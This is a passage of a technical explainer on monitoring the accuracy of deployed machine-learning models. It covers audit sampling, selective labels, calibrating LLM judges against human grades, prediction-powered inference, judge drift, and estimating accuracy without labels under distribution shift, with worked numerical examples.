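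An audit can also favour cases that look uncertain or novel. Each case i has a probability π_i of selection, and the operator divides its label by that probability. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this method, inverse probability weighting, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Suppose the monitor marks 100 of a day's 1,000 cases as uncertain, and the network is right on 55% of those and 93.9% of the rest. The auditors label a quarter of the uncertain cases and one in 36 of the others, about 25 of each. The plain average of these labels would be about 74%. Weighting the uncertain cases by 4 and the others by 36 gives estimates of 55 and 845 correct answers, which is again 90% of all cases.

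*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) adds a model's prediction for every case, including those that nobody labels. Applied to accuracy, its estimate is

accuracy = (1/n) Σ [f_i + (c_i − f_i) × ξ_i/π_i],

where f_i is the predicted probability that the network is right on case i, c_i is 1 if it really is right and 0 if not, and ξ_i is 1 if the auditors label the case and 0 if not. On average ξ_i/π_i equals 1, so the predictions cancel out and the estimate is unbiased even if they are poor. The variance is lowest when π_i is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, √E[(c_i − f_i)²].

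An error on a case where the model was confident can distort the estimate. Suppose a case has f_i = 0.99, so the operator gives it only a 0.2% chance of an audit. If the auditors draw it and the network was wrong, that one label lowers the estimate for a day of 1,000 cases by 0.99/0.002/1,000, or almost 50 percentage points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same weakness in real data. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a post-election survey, using a model deliberately trained on little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than sampling at random.

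They propose mixing the two sampling rules:

π_mixed = (1 − ρ) × π + ρ × (labels available/cases).

The operator chooses ρ to minimise the estimated variance. The operator can also allow for errors in that estimate, which moves the rule closer to random sampling. In large samples, the best mixture is at least as precise as either rule alone. For the invented classifier, ρ = 0.5 gives every case at least a 2.5% chance of an audit, so no single label can move the day's estimate by more than about four points.

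It is unclear how much operators gain by favouring uncertain cases. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for estimates of this type, adaptive sampling by uncertainty is asymptotically no better than labelling at a fixed rate. The gain from stratifying the invented classifier's audits is also modest.

### When only approved cases get a label

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose the invented classifier screens 1,000 applications a day, and the lender follows its predictions:

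| | Applications | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 665 | 35 | yes |
| Rejected | 300 | 235 | 65 | no |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | |

Accuracy on the known outcomes is 665/700, or 95%, but true accuracy is 90%. Suppose a new kind of applicant appears who looks risky but usually repays, and wrong rejections rise from 65 to 135. True accuracy falls to 83%, while accuracy on the known outcomes stays at 95%. Waiting longer will not help, because the missing outcomes never arrive. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

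The most reliable correction is to approve some rejected applicants at random. If the lender grants loans to 5% of them, it gets 15 extra outcomes a day and counts each one 20 times. This is inverse probability weighting again, and it requires every rejected applicant to have a known, nonzero chance of approval. Over a month, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But about 12 of each day's 15 extra loans will default. The lender can reduce these losses by approving borderline applicants more often than those very likely to default.

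If the lender cannot experiment, it might give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if approval is unrelated to whether applicants with the same recorded details would repay. A loan officer who rejects people for unrecorded reasons violates this assumption. The method also needs some approved applicants of every kind, and a strict score threshold leaves none below it. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, the loans a lenient officer approved can show how some of a strict officer's rejected applicants would have repaid, but not applicants whom every officer would reject.

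The lender can still calculate limits on accuracy without any assumption. The 300 rejections might all be right or all wrong, so accuracy lies between 66.5% and 96.5%. That range is too wide to detect a five-point fall, but it shows how much the apparent precision of the 95% figure depends on ignoring the rejected applicants.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

The opposite problem arises when the outcome is known but someone has acted on the prediction. Suppose the classifier predicts which of 1,000 subscribers will cancel. It flags 200, of whom 160 would cancel if left alone, and misses another 60 who would also cancel. The 40 false warnings and 60 misses make 100 errors, so its accuracy is 90%.

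The company sends a discount to everyone with a warning, and half of the 160 who would have cancelled stay. In the records, 120 of the 200 warnings now count as wrong. Adding the 60 missed cancellations gives 180 errors, so measured accuracy is 82%. The eight-point fall comes entirely from correct warnings that the company acted on. A better discount that kept three-quarters of the 160 would lower measured accuracy to 78%. If the company retrained the network on these records, the network would learn that such subscribers tend to stay, and it would stop warning about them.

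An action can also make a wrong prediction come true. If a bank charges people more because its network predicts they will default, the higher payments may push some of them into default, and the network will look more accurate than it was.

A randomly chosen control group avoids both errors. If the company withholds the discount from 20 subscribers, 10% of those with a warning, 16 of them will cancel on average. Counting each control case ten times brings the estimates back to 160 correct warnings and 90% accuracy. This assumes that chance alone decides who goes without the discount and that the control group does not get it some other way. However, the company loses about eight subscribers whom the discount would have kept. A hospital could hardly use this method, because it would have to withhold treatment from patients whom a network correctly identifies as being in danger.

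An operator who cannot use a control group might adjust for the effect of the action, if an earlier trial measured it. If 80 of the warned subscribers cancel, and the trial found that the discount keeps half of those who would otherwise leave, then about 160 would have cancelled without it. This estimate assumes that the discount still works as well as it did in the trial. If it now keeps 60%, only 64 cancel, the company infers 128 correct warnings, and estimated accuracy falls to 86.8% even though the network is as accurate as before.

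Sometimes people can check for the condition behind a predicted event instead of the event itself. A mechanic who replaces a bearing after a warning can record whether it was cracked. This label is available even if the repair prevented a breakdown, but it assumes that a cracked bearing would have failed.

### Judging open-ended outputs

A language model's summary or reply has no single correct answer to compare it with, so before measuring accuracy, the operator has to define what an acceptable output must do, such as answer the question and make no claim that its sources do not support. The definition may also need to cover the steps that lead to the output. Naveed and colleagues point out that when a system retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them, an operator who scores only the answer cannot tell which step failed. An agent, a system that plans and uses tools over many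 steps, can take an unsafe action and still give a correct final answer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes two ways of scoring. Evaluators can compare two answers and choose the better one, or grade each answer separately against a rubric. Separate grades suit monitoring better, because a deployed system normally gives only one answer.

People can grade a few hundred outputs, but not all of them, so many operators use a second language model as a judge. Judges make systematic mistakes, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers as examples. It also notes that most existing evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or correct it by rules of thumb. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases,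 with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall, while three models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) scored between 10.2 and 12.3. But o4-mini scored 30.5 on bias related to length. More recent judges may do better, but an operator has no reason to assume so without testing them.

The test is to have people grade a random sample of the outputs that the judge has graded. *Metric Match* (2026) lists several statistics that researchers use to compare the two sets of grades, including Krippendorff's α for agreement and Spearman's ρ for similarity of ranking. For pass-or-fail grades, a simple count is more informative. Suppose people and a judge grade the same 200 outputs:

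| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 174 | 12 | 186 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The judge and people agree on 186 of the 200 outputs, or 93%, but a judge that passed every output would agree with people on 88%. The judge's sensitivity, its pass rate among outputs that people pass, is 174/176, or 98.9%. Its specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails, is 12/24, or 50%.

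Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.49 here. It measures how much the judge's pass rate changes when the true pass rate changes. If the true pass rate falls eight points, from 88% to 80%, the judge's falls only 3.9 points, from 93% to 89.1%. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval. The sample has only 24 bad outputs, so this judge's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

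Human grades can also be unreliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human graders either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure. An operator can check whether graders agree by having two people grade some of the same outputs independently. If they often disagree, the rubric needs revision before the operator calibrates a judge against it.

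### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few true labels without assuming anything about the quality of the predictions. Suppose the judge has passed 93% of 10,000 further outputs from the same period. On the 200 outputs that people also graded, it passed 186 and they passed 176, so it was too generous by 10/200, or five points. The corrected pass rate is

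93% + (176 − 186)/200 = 93% − 5% = 88%.

The correction is itself uncertain. For each of the 200 outputs, take the human grade minus the judge's grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The difference is −1 for the 12 wrong passes, +1 for the 2 wrong failures and 0 for the rest. Its mean is −0.05 and its variance is 14/200 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The standard error is therefore

√(0.0675/200 + 0.93 × 0.07/10,000) = 0.019,

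or about 1.9 points. The 200 human grades alone give √(0.88 × 0.12/200), or 2.3 points. To reach 1.9 points without the judge, people would have had to grade about 307 outputs.

The human grades alone also give 88% here, but only because the sample happened to be typical. If the 200 outputs had been slightly easier, and the judge had passed 190 of them and people had passed 180, the human grades alone would have given 90%. The corrected estimate would still have been 88%, because the judge's grades on the other 10,000 outputs show that the sample was easier than usual.

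A bad judge can make this estimate worse than human grades alone. With 20 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures, the average correction is still five points, but the standard error rises to 2.7. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the standard remedy, a weight λ on the judge's grades:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the 10,000) + average of (human grade − λ × judge's grade) on the 200.

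Any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, and a well-chosen λ gives a variance no higher than using the human grades alone. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of grades vary together. For the original judge it is about 0.78, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. For the bad judge it is about 0.17, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades and the standard error returns to 2.3 points.

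The method also works for ordinary classifiers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses it for repeated checks of a deployed model and allows that model to supply the predictions. The benefit may be small. If the invented classifier's confidence correctly indicated a 95% chance of being right in group A and 70% in group B, 50 audit labels would give an accuracy estimate about as precise as 56 labels would without the method.

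Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

estimate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the original judge, this is (0.93 + 0.50 − 1)/0.489, which is also 88%. But dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error, in points |
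|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 93% | 0.3 |
| 200 human grades alone | 88% | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 88% | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.78 | 88% | 1.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 88% | 2.9 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but it is the only method whose estimate is wrong. Judging more outputs would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true accuracy.

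Lee and colleagues accept the larger variance because their correction can remain valid when the human grades come from an earlier period. Suppose the true pass rate falls to 80% the next month, the judge passes 89.1% of outputs, and nobody has graded any new ones. Subtracting the previous month's five-point difference gives 84.1%, which understates the fall by half, while the sensitivity and specificity formula gives 80%.

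That result holds only if the judge is as good at spotting the new bad outputs as the old ones. If the new mistakes are subtler and specificity drops from 50% to 40%, the judge passes 91.1% of outputs, and the formula also gives 84.1%. Fiedler's tests suggest that such changes are a serious risk. He had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.18 and 0.53. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions. In one of the two subjects, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

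An operator who replaces the deployed model should therefore have people grade some of the new model's outputs, even if the judge stays the same. For routine monitoring, having people grade a small random sample of outputs in every period is safer than relying on an old calibration, because the prediction-powered estimate then does not require the judge's errors to stay constant.

### When the judge drifts

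*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people as the outputs or the application's policies change. The judge can also change while the outputs stay the same, if its provider replaces the underlying model without notice or someone edits its prompt. *PromptOps* warns that a prompt revision that corrects known mistakes can introduce new ones on cases the judge used to handle well.

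Li uses a fixed set of "anchors" to tell whether the judge has changed or the system has become worse. Anchors are outputs that people graded before monitoring began, and the current judge grades them again at regular intervals. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge.

In Li's main experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 answers in a stream of 1,200. Average scores moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one regraded for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors, and one regraded for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four runs. On a second data set, made up of summaries, the method detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs with the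 larger set of anchors.

Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores and could make the system seem to have got worse. The procedure reports a change in the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards. With a limit of 300 answers, it correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all runs on the summaries. In half of these runs the system had also got worse. The procedure still reports only the change in the judge, because an alarm from the main monitor is not reliable evidence about the system when the judge's scoring has changed. The operator has to recalibrate the judge and measure again.

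Fresh human grades can reveal that an unchanged judge has become worse at grading new kinds of output, which anchors cannot do. If the gap between the judge's grades and people's grades widens on current outputs but not on the anchors, the outputs have probably changed. If it widens on both, the judge has probably changed. Li adds that the anchors become outdated if people's standards change, so they need new grades from time to time.

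Judge drift does not bias a prediction-powered estimate as long as the same version of the judge grades both the large set and the human-graded sample. If the provider switches versions halfway through the month, the operator should regrade everything with one version or calculate a separate correction for each version. The operator therefore needs to store the judge's version and prompt with every grade.

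A planned switch to a newer judge also needs a test, and comparing average scores is not enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could make their scores comparable. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores almost useless, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal and its lists of defects distinguished good proposals from flawed ones.

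Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before switching judges. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the new judge hardly separates good cases from flawed ones, the operator should not use the new judge. If the ranking changes by more than it does when the same version grades twice, the operator should regrade the old cases or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, recalibrating is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the test then gave plausible diagnoses for two further pairs of models. The test cases have to resemble the operator's own, because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

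## Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who cannot wait for outcomes or pay for enough audits can try to estimate accuracy from the labelled reference data, the new inputs and the network's outputs. Unlike a drift test's result, the estimate is in percentage points of accuracy, so the operator can compare it directly with the tolerance. But each method relies on an assumption about how the correct answers relate to the new inputs or outputs, which unlabelled data cannot fully confirm.

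### Importance weighting

Importance weighting adjusts the reference data to resemble the current inputs. Each reference case x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_ref(x),

which is above 1 if such inputs have become more common and below 1 if they have become rarer. The estimate is

accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) c_i,

where the sum runs over the n reference cases, and c_i is 1 if the network was right on case i and 0 if not.

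The invented classifier correctly classified 3,800 of the 4,000 reference cases in group A and 700 of the 1,000 in group B. If group B grows from 20% to 50% of cases, each reference case in group B gets a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 and each one in group A gets 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. The estimate is then (0.625 × 3,800 + 2.5 × 700)/5,000 = 82.5%, which equals the true accuracy. If instead the mix stays the same but accuracy on group A falls to 89%, every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 90% although true accuracy is 85.2%.

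An operator who does not know the groups has to estimate the weights. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) uses a domain classifier for this. If the classifier gives an input the probability h of being new, the weight is (n_ref/n_new) × h/(1 − h). Estimating the weights becomes harder as the number of input variables grows, and it fails for new inputs unlike any in the reference data, because there is no similar reference case to weight more heavily.

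Large weights make the estimate imprecise. In the example above, the 5,000 weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as 3,200 unweighted ones would. If group B had made up only 2% of the reference data before growing to half of all cases, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 390 unweighted cases, because 100 cases would have to represent half the traffic.

These weights are correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, the operator weights each reference case by its class's new share divided by its old share, which the operator can estimate from the network's outputs. For example, the symptom occurs in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. If a classifier predicts illness whenever the symptom is present and now flags 31% of people, the share who are ill must be (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%.

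Some methods allow more complicated changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) lets class proportions change differently in each group, as long as the network's error rates for each class within a group stay the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the labels and a few input variables shift together. In a comparison with linear models, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848 for its own method and about 0.14 for the alternatives, including versions of the 2022 method.

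### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Any method that uses only the new inputs, the network's outputs and the old reference data has the same problem that importance weighting had on group A. Like the input tests, it must give the same results, on average, before and after concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. An estimate of 90% is 4.8 points too high after the change, while an estimate of 87.6%, halfway between the two true values, is wrong by 2.4 points every day. The network's outputs would look the same even if the correct answers changed so much that it was always wrong.

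In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Suppose the operator knows the old joint distribution P(X,Y) and the new input distribution P(X) perfectly. Without restrictions on the classifier, these determine its accuracy on the new data if and only if they allow just one P(Y|X) for that data. If they allowed two, some classifier would be more accurate under one than under the other, and the operator could not tell which applied. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

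So no method works for every kind of shift, and Garg and colleagues show that a method can't even be right for both covariate shift and label shift. In the symptom example, the simple classifier is right about 89% of people at first, when 17% have the symptom. Then that share rises to 31%. Under label shift, 30% of people are now ill, and accuracy is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 87%. Under covariate shift, 47.1% of people with the symptom are ill and 97.6% of those without it are healthy, as before, so accuracy is 0.31 × 0.471 + 0.69 × 0.976 = 81.9%. The operator has the same data in both cases, so only knowledge of what caused the change can justify choosing one estimate.

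Results about learning a new classifier support the same conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting the training cases greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two variables in which no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data is enough to determine which variable to use for prediction.

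More recent theory has not removed the limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns sets of possible answers that must include the correct one with a given probability. It explains that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X) but cannot show which of the compatible labelling mechanisms produced the data. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses a well-known bound on the error under a shift. One term in the bound measures whether a single classifier could fit both the old and the new labels, and estimating this term generally requires new labels.

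These theorems allow accurate estimates when a suitable assumption holds, but the operator may still need a lot of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of cases needed for learning can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

### Averaging the network's confidence

The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence in its answers to m new cases:

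accuracy = (1/m) Σ s_i,

where s_i is the highest softmax value for case i. This works if the network is calibrated on the new cases, meaning that it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If the invented classifier gives 95% confidence to group A and 70% to group B, the average is 90% on a normal day and 82.5% when group B grows to half of all cases. It stays at 90% if accuracy on group A falls to 89%, because the confidence values do not change.

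Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the model is calibrated, and derive a margin of error. They treat each prediction as a coin toss with probability s_i of being correct. The number of correct predictions has variance Σ s_i(1 − s_i), which is 80 for the invented classifier's 1,000 cases on a normal day. The day's accuracy should therefore lie within about 1.8 percentage points of the estimate 95% of the time. This margin does not account for error from poor calibration.

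Large networks are often overconfident. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled data. Garg and colleagues found that this usually helped when they used average confidence to estimate accuracy. On natural changes to ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs and sketches, it reduced the estimate's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points. However, Guillory and colleagues had reported that average confidence did better without temperature scaling.

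Another correction is to add the change in average confidence to the reference accuracy. Suppose the example classifier's average confidence is 99% in group A and 85% in group B, which gives 96.2% across the reference data. If group B grows to half of all cases, the average falls by 4.2 points to 92%. This "difference of confidences" method gives an estimated accuracy of 90% − 4.2% = 85.8%, which is closer to the true 82.5% but still too high. The estimate is exact only if the network is overconfident by the same amount before and after the shift.

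A perfectly calibrated network can lose its calibration when only the mix of groups in its data changes. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to some inputs from each of two groups, and is right on 85% of these inputs in group A and 60% in group B. With four of these inputs from group A for every one from group B, it is right on 80% of them, which matches its confidence. With equal numbers from each group, it is right on only 72.5%, but its confidence is still 80%.

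Białek and colleagues address this with PAPE, a method that combines calibration with importance weighting. It weights the reference cases to match the current inputs, then refits the relation between confidence and correctness. In the example, it would map 80% confidence to 72.5% accuracy. They prove that the error of the accuracy estimate cannot exceed the calibration error remaining on the new data. The method still assumes covariate shift, and they state that it will not work under concept drift.

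### Counting confident predictions

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses confidence only to rank cases. The operator finds a threshold t such that the share of reference cases with confidence below t equals the network's error rate on those cases. The estimate is then

accuracy = share of new cases with confidence of at least t.

Garg and colleagues often got better results when they replaced confidence with negative entropy, Σ_c q_c log q_c, which is highest when the network puts all its probability on one class.

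The method assumes that a threshold that matches the error rate on the reference data will also match the error rate on the new data. For the invented classifier, 10% of the reference cases must fall below t. If 5% of group A and 30% of group B fall below it, the same as the groups' error rates, the method correctly estimates 82.5% accuracy after group B grows to half the data. If 2.5% of group A and 40% of group B fall below it instead, the threshold fits the reference data equally well, but the estimate after the shift is 78.8%, almost four points too low.

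Kivimäki and colleagues found a similar bias in simulations. They generated correct and wrong predictions from the confidence values, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. As they lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%, average confidence followed it closely, while ATC increasingly underestimated it. The set-up guaranteed a good result for average confidence, but the results show that ATC can be wrong even when calibration is nearly perfect.

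### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train a second network with a different random seed and count how often the two disagree on new inputs. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, this disagreement rate was about equal to their error rate on test images.

Calibration can explain this. Suppose that 90% of the networks the operator could have trained would answer "fraud" for a certain kind of case, and that 90% of these cases are frauds. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%. A randomly chosen network is wrong if it answers "fraud" for an honest case (0.90 × 0.10) or "honest" for a fraud (0.10 × 0.90), which also adds up to 18%. The two rates match because the share of networks giving each answer equals the share of cases for which that answer is correct.

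In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that this calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels. Two networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, so low disagreement does not prove high accuracy. If the correct answers to familiar inputs change, both networks will keep giving the old ones.

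### Training models to disagree or to predict errors

*Detectron*, the method in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains additional networks to agree with the deployed network on the training data but disagree with it on a batch of new inputs. Doing both is hard if the new inputs closely resemble the training data, but easy if the training data don't determine the answers to the new inputs.

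The operator does the same with a batch of held-out reference inputs and compares the results. If the networks disagree on 12 of 100 reference inputs but 40 of 100 new ones, the deployed network's answers to the new inputs are less well supported. This difference can serve as an alarm but does not estimate accuracy, because the deployed network might still be right on all 40. The method requires extra training for each batch and assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed.

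A suitability filter tests whether accuracy on new data is within the tolerance. A small model fitted to labelled cases uses signals such as confidence and entropy to estimate the probability that each answer is right. A statistical test then compares the average probability on the new data with the average on reference data. If group B grows to 23% of the invented classifier's cases, the estimated loss of accuracy is 0.75 points with a standard error of about 0.36, so the filter can rule out a loss of two points. But if accuracy on group A falls to 89% while the inputs stay the same, the network will usually still pass, because the signals do not change.

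The second model can also predict errors directly from the inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that this can be easier than predicting the correct answer, because the second model only needs to recognise the groups on which the main model does badly. They trained main models on four tabular data sets after removing much of the data for certain kinds of case, then gradually put those cases back. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but with a suitable threshold they typically found between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually, less than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false positives.

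Amoukou and colleagues turn these flags into an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate by assuming that low-error cases wrongly flagged as high-error make up no larger a share of the data in use than of the reference data. They found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. The assumption limits false alarms but does not ensure that the method detects every harmful change.

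### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared several methods on images and text. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling. ATC uses negative entropy here, and the importance weights depend only on the network's confidence.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
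|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial changes | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error on the last data set was 11.4 points, which would make the estimate useless to an operator with a two-point tolerance. The networks tested on that data set sorted living things into 17 broad classes, and the new images showed kinds within those classes that were absent from training.

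Kivimäki and colleagues point out that researchers had tested these methods on sets of thousands or tens of thousands of cases, while an operator often has only hundreds. They also found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the situation.

Białek and colleagues found a very different ranking in their experiments on census data. They trained five types of model, including a neural network, on 2015 data for five prediction tasks in each US state. They used 2016 data as the reference and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 cases from 2017 and 2018. After excluding unsuitable cases, they had 959 combinations of data and model and 36,557 batches. They measured the errors of their estimates in standard errors, the typical random variation of performance in a batch of that size.

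| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

ATC was hardly better than assuming no change, while importance weighting and calibrated confidence did well. Even a perfect estimate of the underlying accuracy would have an error of about 0.8, because accuracy varies by chance between batches. PAPE therefore had little room for improvement on accuracy. Assuming no change was already accurate enough for changes of less than two standard errors.

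The census data have a modest number of meaningful columns, which suits methods that estimate density ratios. Most of the researchers work for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be valuable. An operator should test several methods on labeled past batches from the same application before relying on any of them.

### When the pipeline changes as well as the population

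Many of these methods assume that the cases themselves have changed. The software that prepares the inputs may also have changed, which calls for a different calculation. Leest and colleagues tested this with the music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. They measured performance with the F1 score, which ignores correct negative predictions:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the leavers whom the model identifies, FP the false warnings and FN the leavers it misses. If a model identifies 80 of 100 leavers and gives 80 false warnings, F1 is 160/260, or 0.62. A perfect model scores 1.

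Importance weighting has been compared with optimal transport, which pairs new cases with reference cases so that the total mismatch between partners, often measured by squared distance, is as small as possible. If the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and a fault adds 10 to each, optimal transport pairs 11 with 1, 12 with 2 and 13 with 3. Each new case then takes its partner's label, and the operator scores the model's predictions against these labels. The labels are right in this example because the fault changed the recorded values but not the outcomes.

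Leest and colleagues simulated a change in user behaviour by including more users with low activity. They simulated a failed table join by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 random draws.

| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
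| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails after the broken join because a recorded activity of zero no longer reliably means that a user is inactive. Suppose 5% of users are really inactive and 60% of them will leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. After the fault, about 52% of users have a recorded activity of zero, but only 15% of these will leave. Importance weighting still uses 60%. Users behave as before, but P(Y|X) has changed for the recorded inputs.

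Optimal transport has the opposite problem. After a real fall in activity, it assigns users labels from a population in which fewer people had left. Its error of 0.41 is more than three times the error from assuming no change.

When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the smallest error, probably by luck. F1 tends to rise when leavers become more common, even if the model identifies the same share of them, so the change in behaviour may have partly offset the drop caused by the failed join.

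Other work on optimal transport has also had mixed results. In the census experiments, a version that compares the model's scores with reference labels estimated accuracy with an error of 2.10 standard errors, which was worse than assuming no change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that its transport method's errors were mostly below 0.1, and that the method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses transport to estimate labels and then divides the expected loss of performance among the input variables. It acknowledges that such estimates are feasible only under additional constraints.

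Leest and colleagues address this by reproducing both kinds of change in the labelled reference data. Suppose a fault has left age missing for 60% of current users, and the pipeline fills the gaps with a default of 33. The operator deletes age from reference cases until 60% lack it, then fills those gaps with 33 as well. Next, the operator weights the reference cases to match the current population, using only variables the fault has not affected, such as country and activity. The operator then runs the model on the altered cases and scores its predictions against the known labels.

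Suppose that reproducing a fault lowers the invented classifier's accuracy to 90% on group A and 60% on group B, and that group B has grown to half of all cases. The estimated accuracy with both changes is 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 60% = 75%. Reproducing only the fault would give 84%, and reproducing only the change in the mix of groups would give 82.5%.

Leest and colleagues describe procedures for six kinds of fault:

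- a missing field
- a failed join
- an out-of-date snapshot
- a delay in processing recent events
- a changed mapping, such as payment codes that now stand for different payment types
- an update to a whole group of calculations

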